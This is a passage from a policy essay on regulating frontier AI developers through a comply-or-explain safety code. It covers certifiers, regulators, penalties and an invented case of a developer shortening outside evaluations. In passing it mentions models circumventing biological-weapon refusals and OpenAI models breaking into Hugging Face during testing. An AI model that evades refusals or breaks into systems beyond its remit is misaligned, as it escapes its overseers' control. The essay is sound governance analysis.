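Ball proposes that governments authorise several competing private bodies to check whether developers meet a heightened standard of care, instead of relying on a central regulator or on publicity. Joining a body would be voluntary, and developers that joined would be protected from lawsuits over what their customers do with their models. Ball considers a central regulator a poor choice for both practical and political reasons, and doubts that traditional regulation can adapt fast enough.

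Such a body would have access, and some power if it could withdraw the certification. But the legal protection would remove much of an insurer's reason to care about misuse, and developers could shop around for a lenient certifier. Ball includes safeguards against certifiers competing by lowering their standards, so the proposal depends on how well governments supervise them.

### The case for a regulator that decides

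Supporters of a stronger regulator, such as Benifei, can point first to the developer's conflict of interest. The people who write the explanation work for the company that gains from the release, and the outsiders with the best access to its evidence are often its investors, customers or paid reviewers. A public official has no financial interest in the release, though politics may influence the decision.

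Competition makes the conflict worse. Virkkunen said some companies were under pressure and might release products they had not tested enough, according to cash.ch's *Brüssel fordert Infos von OpenAI und Anthropic wegen KI-Angriffen*. A developer that spends an extra month on tests can lose customers to a rival that skips them. Homewood and colleagues also note, citing Meta and OpenAI, that some companies define acceptable risk relative to what their competitors have released. Suppose one developer drops a safeguard because its rival has no equivalent, and the rival then relaxes another safeguard for the same reason. Both explanations would be accurate, but both companies would be less safe. A regulator can break this pattern by asking every developer the same question and holding them all to the same standard.

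The third argument is that readers can spot a missing reason or a changed explanation, as they did with Google's two answers about Deep Think, but cannot check a technical claim, such as that a model lacks long-range autonomy, when the developer holds the model and the test results. The AI Office can ask for both. Virkkunen herself said that advanced models were becoming harder to evaluate, which suggests that outsiders without access will become even less able to check such claims.

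Those who favour publicity can reasonably reply that the regulator may have little power in practice. Forty people cannot examine every claim by ten companies, and the office has had trouble getting models to test. Benifei accepts the criticism about staffing but wants to strengthen the office, with more resources, technical staff, political backing and operational independence. Uuk reports that Axel Voss, a German member of the European Parliament, has also said that enforcement is below the level he would like. Hiring more experts would address the staffing problem better than the political one, because it would not make Europe less dependent on American technology.

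Secrecy is another problem. The European Commission says its rules have already forced developers to hand over information, but Regnier declined to give details, and members of the Scientific Panel sign confidentiality declarations. Some of this secrecy is necessary for security. But if the AI Office privately accepted a poor reason, journalists and researchers could not criticise the decision, because they would not know that the developer had given a reason.

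## What a comply-or-explain rule for an AI safety code would contain

Some parts of a comply-or-explain rule for frontier AI already exist in law. *From Principles to Rules* (Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024), a book chapter on regulating frontier AI, gives advice on how specific the requirements should be. The remaining parts are inferences from the company record, and nobody seems to have tried them on AI developers.

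| Choice | A workable answer | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Requirements no explanation can excuse | A short core, including no release while the risks are unacceptable | In the EU Code, for signatories |
| How specific to be | Measurable provisions under broad principles | Schuett and colleagues propose principles first and more rules later; combining this with comply or explain is an inference |
| Timing | Notice of departures ten business days before release, plus a yearly statement | The EU Code and SB 53 require reports by release; the earlier notice is an inference |
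| Publicity | Public reasons, with dangerous details for the regulator only | SB 53 allows justified redactions; a public register of secret departures is an inference |
| Expiry | With the next model, or after 12 months | Inference |
| Penalties | Fines for false explanations; an empty one counts as none | Fines exist in the EU and California; the treatment of empty explanations is an inference |

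### Requirements that no explanation can excuse

Comply or explain seems badly suited to the risks that a frontier AI code exists to prevent, because an explanation cannot undo a catastrophe. If a developer skips a test and its model then helps someone start an epidemic, it is too late for readers who reject the developer's reasons to get the decision corrected.

The usual way to meet this objection would be to split the code. Some requirements would be mandatory, like the FCA's rule on controlling shareholders. For the others, a developer that did not comply would have to explain why before release, while there was still time to object.

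A requirement belongs in the non-waivable core if breaking it could cause irreversible harm, experts agree that every developer should meet it, and a regulator can tell whether a developer has met it. Measure 4.2 of the EU Code is a good candidate. It allows signatories to proceed with developing, releasing or using a model only if they have determined that its systemic risks are acceptable. Otherwise they must take measures such as withholding or recalling the model. They must also add safeguards and assess the risks again.

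The core should also include the duties that keep explanations honest. It would make no sense to let a developer lie, hide a serious incident or refuse the regulator access as long as it explained why. The EU Code sets short deadlines for reporting incidents, such as five days for a serious cybersecurity breach involving the model.

However, Measure 4.2 lets the developer write the criteria for an acceptable risk, so a developer could meet a non-waivable requirement by setting a low standard. Drafters could set some of the criteria in the code, for instance by naming the safeguards a model must have once it can help a beginner make a biological weapon. But experts would have to agree on those safeguards, and Anthropic has already argued that the strongest protection for model weights is beyond any one company. A developer that could not meet the requirement would have to stop, which supporters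 of a core would say is the core's purpose.

Splitting the code also gives up some of the flexibility that makes comply or explain attractive. A developer with a better method than the core requires has to wait for an amendment, so the regulator must get the core requirements right. This is a reason to keep the core short, but a short core will miss dangers that nobody foresaw when writing it. Explaining before release also takes developers time, and it does not address harm that occurs earlier, as when OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face during testing.

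Much of the objection therefore stands. Binding rules would have to deal with the worst foreseeable outcomes, and comply or explain would govern only how developers test, document and manage their models. Those practices still matter because a developer that tests badly may wrongly conclude that a risk is acceptable.

### How specific the provisions should be

Schuett and colleagues contrast a rule, such as a speed limit of 70 miles per hour, with a principle, such as a requirement to drive at a reasonable speed. Rules give more certainty and are usually cheaper to enforce, but they become outdated quickly and encourage people to satisfy the wording and ignore the purpose. The chapter cites Volkswagen's diesel emissions scandal as an example. Principles last longer and let companies find better methods, but it is harder for a regulator to decide whether a company has followed one.

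For frontier AI, Schuett and colleagues recommend starting mostly with high-level principles, having regulators and third parties closely oversee how developers apply them, and urgently building up the regulator's capacity. The requirements would probably become more specific over time. They assume that the risks are poorly understood, that many safety practices are new, and that regulators are better at assessing a company's practices than at writing detailed rules. They accept that people who reject these assumptions might prefer more rules.

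Comply or explain changes this trade-off, because a specific provision does less damage when a developer may depart from it. A drafter could therefore write specific provisions earlier than would be wise for binding rules. But the chapter says regulators should often prescribe specific behaviour or keep considerable oversight where companies' incentives diverge from the public interest. It assumes that AI developers' incentives do diverge, so the freedom to depart would need close supervision.

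A provision must also be specific enough that someone who knows the facts can tell whether the developer followed it. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), a template for developers, has the company run lighter tests at "appropriate" points during development. That word alone would leave the timing to the developer, but the template lists examples, including each doubling of effective compute, a measure of the computing power behind a model that accounts for better training methods. Anyone with the training records could count the doublings and the tests. However, the list ends in "and/or", so a developer might claim that it could choose among the examples.

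The EU Code has the same problem with testing time. Under the Code, 20 business days is suitable for most cases, so a developer that gave outside evaluators only eight could call its case an exception and would not have to explain the shorter period. To make such a departure visible, a drafter could require that outside evaluators have at least 20 business days with the final version of a model before its release.

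The drafter must also decide how much of a provision a developer can omit before it counts as a departure. Under the Financial Reporting Council's guidance on the standard for audit committees, a company can comply with the UK code by following only the relevant points of the standard, if it makes clear which points it followed. It has to disclose a departure only if it follows none of them. An AI developer could use a similar rule to skip the hardest test in a list and still claim compliance. Giving each important practice its own provision would prevent this but would make the code longer.

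Specific provisions will still need revision. According to Schuett and colleagues, American nuclear regulators first imposed detailed requirements on power plants, but moved towards principles from the 1990s because the requirements had not prevented major accidents such as Three Mile Island and were considered overly burdensome. A safety code should therefore be quicker to amend than the law that requires developers to report against it.

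### When the explanation is due

An annual report would come too late to inform most decisions about a model. So would a report that arrives on the day of release, which the EU Code and SB 53 allow.

Under the EU Code, signatories must approve their framework at least two weeks before placing the model on the market and give the AI Office access to it within five business days of approval. The office should therefore see the framework about a week before release. No such deadline applies to the Model Report, which contains the developer's reasons for releasing that particular model.

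A comply-or-explain rule could fill this gap by requiring developers to submit a short notice, at least ten business days before release, that lists the provisions they will not follow and their reasons. Unlike a full Model Report, the notice could be ready before the final test results. The figure of ten business days is a judgement, meant to give the regulator time to ask a question and read the answer. Developers would complain about the wait, and those with an urgent security fix would need an exemption.

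The notice would differ from a request for approval because the developer could go ahead when the ten days ended, unless it had broken a core requirement. But a regulator that kept asking for changes during that time might gradually gain something like a power of approval, since developers would have little reason to refuse if it could also fine them.

A yearly statement would still be necessary for practices that do not depend on a release, such as security reviews. It would also require the developer to say whether it had followed the whole code, which gives a regulator a definite claim to check. For models used only internally, the notice should come before extensive use begins. SB 53 already requires large developers to send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use every three months, or on another reasonable schedule,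 according to the text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025).

### What the public sees

The public should normally learn which provision the developer departed from, why, and when the departure will end. The developer could give technical details to the regulator alone if publishing them would help an attacker or reveal a trade secret. SB 53 requires developers to keep the unredacted text for five years, so an investigator could later check whether a redaction was justified.

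Making every explanation confidential might produce more candid ones. Companies seem to hide departures from a code when they fear investors' disapproval, and AI developers may fear bad publicity as much. California's legislators moved some way in this direction with SB 53. According to an analysis prepared for the Legislature, they changed the bill to remove risk assessments for internal models from public disclosure. The state receives summaries in confidence.

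If explanations were confidential, only a small regulator would read them. A public register could still record every departure, including those with secret reasons. For example, it might record that a developer had departed from a provision on protecting model weights and that the regulator held the explanation. Even this could alert a thief to a possible weakness, so the register might have to group security departures together or publish them after a delay.

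External evaluators are another source of information. Under the EU Code, signatories include available reports from these evaluators in the Model Report, but the evaluators control publication of their findings. If they published, readers could compare their account with the developer's.

### When a departure expires

A departure should expire when the developer releases its next model or after 12 months, whichever comes first. The developer could renew it only by reporting what had happened since the last explanation. Without a limit, a developer could use a reason that was good for one model to excuse departures for many later ones, much as the board in the FRC's example put off its outside review for three years.

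The EU Code already puts a time limit on one exemption. Signatories can avoid some duties for a model that is about as safe as an older "safe reference model". If the older model loses that status, they have six months to find another reference model or meet those duties.

Expiry would force a developer whose alternative is better than the provision to defend the same method every year. The code should therefore have a way to accept the alternative permanently. After a second renewal, for example, the regulator could be required either to add the method to the code or to ask the developer publicly why it still does not comply. That would turn the EU Code's idea of "wider adoption" for better methods into a procedure.

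### False, empty and weak explanations

A false explanation deserves a fine because it is useless to readers, and both SB 53 and the AI Act allow such fines. SB 53 exempts statements that a developer made in good faith and that were reasonable under the circumstances. An analysis for a California State Assembly committee lists this exemption among the limits added to the bill. The exemption has a good argument behind it, since developers often have to estimate what a model can do, and without it their lawyers would probably replace estimates with boilerplate. But it also protects a developer whose reasonable conclusion that its model lacks a dangerous ability turns out to be wrong.

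An empty explanation is harder to punish than a missing one. SB 53 sets fines for failing to publish a "compliant document" but does not say what a justification must contain, so a vague one may comply. Under the AI Act, the European Commission can fine a developer for supplying incomplete information, which might cover an empty answer to a formal request.

A comply-or-explain rule could use the FRC's five criteria as the minimum contents of an explanation. The regulator would return any explanation that lacked a reason, a risk assessment or a date. If the developer did not fix it before release, the departure would count as unexplained and therefore as a breach. The regulator would check only that the explanation had these contents and that they were specific to the model.

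The regulator should not fine a developer for a complete but weak explanation, because such fines would turn the provisions into binding rules. It could publish its disagreement instead. If developers kept giving weak reasons for departing from an important provision, the legislature could move that provision into the mandatory core.

### When a developer would admit a departure

A developer that considers only its costs will admit a departure when

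**cost of admitting it < chance of detection × penalty for concealing it**

The cost of admitting a departure includes delays, extra questions from the regulator and lost customers. Suppose, for illustration, that this cost is $5 million for a developer that cut its outside tests short, and that the developer has a 20% chance of being caught if it falsely claims full compliance.

SB 53 caps the penalty at $1 million per violation, so with a 20% chance of detection, the expected penalty for concealing a departure is at most $200,000 for a single violation. Admitting the departure would cost the developer $5 million, so hiding it would save $4 million even if detection were certain. At a 20% chance of detection, admitting would be cheaper only if the attorney general could prove more than 25 separate violations.

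The AI Act allows fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover, or $600 million for a developer with a turnover of $20 billion. Twenty percent of that is $120 million, so admitting the departure is now far cheaper than hiding it.

The table adds two penalties that California considered. According to the Legislature's analysis, amendments to SB 53 reduced its maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million. Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* compares the law with an earlier bill that set penalties of up to 10% of the cost of a model's computing power for a first violation and 30% for later ones. The table uses an assumed computing cost of $500 million and an exchange rate of one dollar per euro.

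| Maximum penalty | Amount | Expected penalty at a 20% chance of detection | Chance of detection above which admitting is cheaper |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | $1 million | $0.2 million | None |
| SB 53 before the reduction | $10 million | $2 million | 50% |
| Earlier California bill, first violation | $50 million | $10 million | 10% |
| AI Act, turnover of $500 million | $15 million | $3 million | 33% |
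| AI Act, turnover of $20 billion | $600 million | $120 million | 0.8% |

These are maximums, and actual fines would probably be lower. SB 53 ties the amount to the severity of the violation. The European Commission must consider the gravity and duration of the breach and hear the developer before fining it, and the EU's Court of Justice can reduce or cancel the fine. In this example, a fine above $25 million, about 4% of the maximum, would be enough to give the larger developer a financial reason to be honest, but a developer that expected no fine would still have none.

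Damage to a developer's reputation may matter more than the fine. If the developer would lose $30 million of business when customers learned it had hidden a departure, the expected cost of concealment under SB 53 rises to $6.2 million, and admitting the departure becomes cheaper than hiding it.

The formula leaves out the fine that a developer risks under SB 53 by admitting that it broke its own framework. A comply-or-explain rule would remove the fine for an open, explained departure and keep it for a hidden one. This would give developers a reason to disclose departures, but some departures that the law now punishes would go unpunished.

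Deviations from some provisions are easier to detect than deviations from others. Outside evaluators know exactly how many days of access they had, and the EU Code lets a signatory have them report their access directly to the AI Office instead of describing it in its Model Report. If the Code required this, a developer could hardly hide a short test. Outsiders would find it much harder to detect that a developer had ignored a warning from its own staff. Illinois's audits may help there, since auditors will assess internal controls and governance processes as well as deviations, according to Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026).

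### An invented example: eight days of testing instead of twenty

The developer, the code and both explanations in this example are invented. The code is a revised EU Code under a comply-or-explain rule. Its Provision 12 requires developers to give outside evaluators at least 20 business days of access to the final version of a model before release. The developer, which has a turnover of $20 billion, plans to give them eight. It sends its notice on Monday 1 February and will release the model on 15 February, ten business days later.

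The boilerplate explanation reads:

> We are committed to the highest standards of safety. Independent experts are evaluating the model before release, and we are satisfied that they have enough time and access given the risks.

The good explanation reads:

> We are not following Provision 12. Our two outside evaluators will have eight business days with the final version of this model before release, from 1 to 10 February. They spent 15 days on an earlier version and found a way round its refusals on biological weapons, so we retrained it. The model our customers use now has the same weakness. Waiting until the full 20 days end on 26 February would keep that older model in use for longer, and withdrawing it would cut off about 40,000 businesses. Eight days is too short for the longest biology tests, so the evaluators could miss a dangerous ability. Until they finish, we will offer the new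 model only to existing business customers whose identity we have checked, and we will not publish its weights. The evaluators will keep their access until 26 February, and we will publish their conclusions by 12 March. We will withdraw the new model at once if they find that it crosses our biology threshold. We have booked 25 days of testing for our next model.

The public version should leave out the weakness in the current model until customers have moved to the new one, because publishing it earlier would show attackers what to look for.

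| Criterion | Boilerplate | Good explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Context | **Not met.** Mentions neither the provision nor the eight days | **Met.** Gives the provision, the dates and the cause |
| Rationale | **Not met.** Says only that the developer is satisfied | **Partly.** Argues against waiting and against withdrawing the old model, but the case against withdrawal is mostly commercial |
| Risks and mitigation | **Not met.** | **Met.** Says what the tests could miss and limits who can use the model |
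| Timescale | **Not met.** | **Met.** Gives dates for the end of the tests and for their publication |
| Clear and persuasive | **Not met.** Implies that the developer has complied | **Partly.** Clear, but readers have only the developer's word for how serious the weakness was |

These marks measure only the text, so the next step depends on what each judge can check.

If the notice used the boilerplate, the AI Office might miss the departure. If it spotted the departure, it could return the notice and demand the missing details before 15 February. Otherwise it would probably learn about the eight days from the Model Report on release day, when customers would already have the model. It could then ask why the notice did not mention Provision 12, and consider a fine for misleading information. The developer would answer that "sufficient" was its honest opinion.

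The good explanation would let the AI Office act sooner. The office could call the evaluators that week to confirm the weakness and ask which tests they would have to postpone. If the evaluators thought those tests were the important ones, the office could press the developer to restrict access further. It could not block the release just because it disagreed, but it could step in if the evidence showed that the developer had no basis for calling the risk acceptable. It could also ask the developer to turn its two dates into binding commitments.

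Other judges would have less influence before release. A bank using the developer's current model could wait until 12 March to adopt the new one, and an insurer could exclude misuse of the new model from its cover until the tests were complete. Neither would know to do so from the boilerplate. Researchers could say publicly whether eight days was enough for the biology tests, and journalists could check on 12 March whether the developer had published the results. Investors could ask why the developer had not allowed time for retraining, though many would be pleased with the earlier release.

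Public authorities in the United States and auditors would probably act later. California's attorney general could act if the developer had also promised 20 days in its own framework, or had made a false statement about following that framework. An Illinois auditor could compare the access records with the framework, but the audit report might not appear until the following year.

If the evaluators found on 26 February that the new model crossed the biology threshold, the developer would have to withdraw the model, as it had promised. It could do so because it had not published the weights. However, customers would keep anything they had learned from the model since 15 February.
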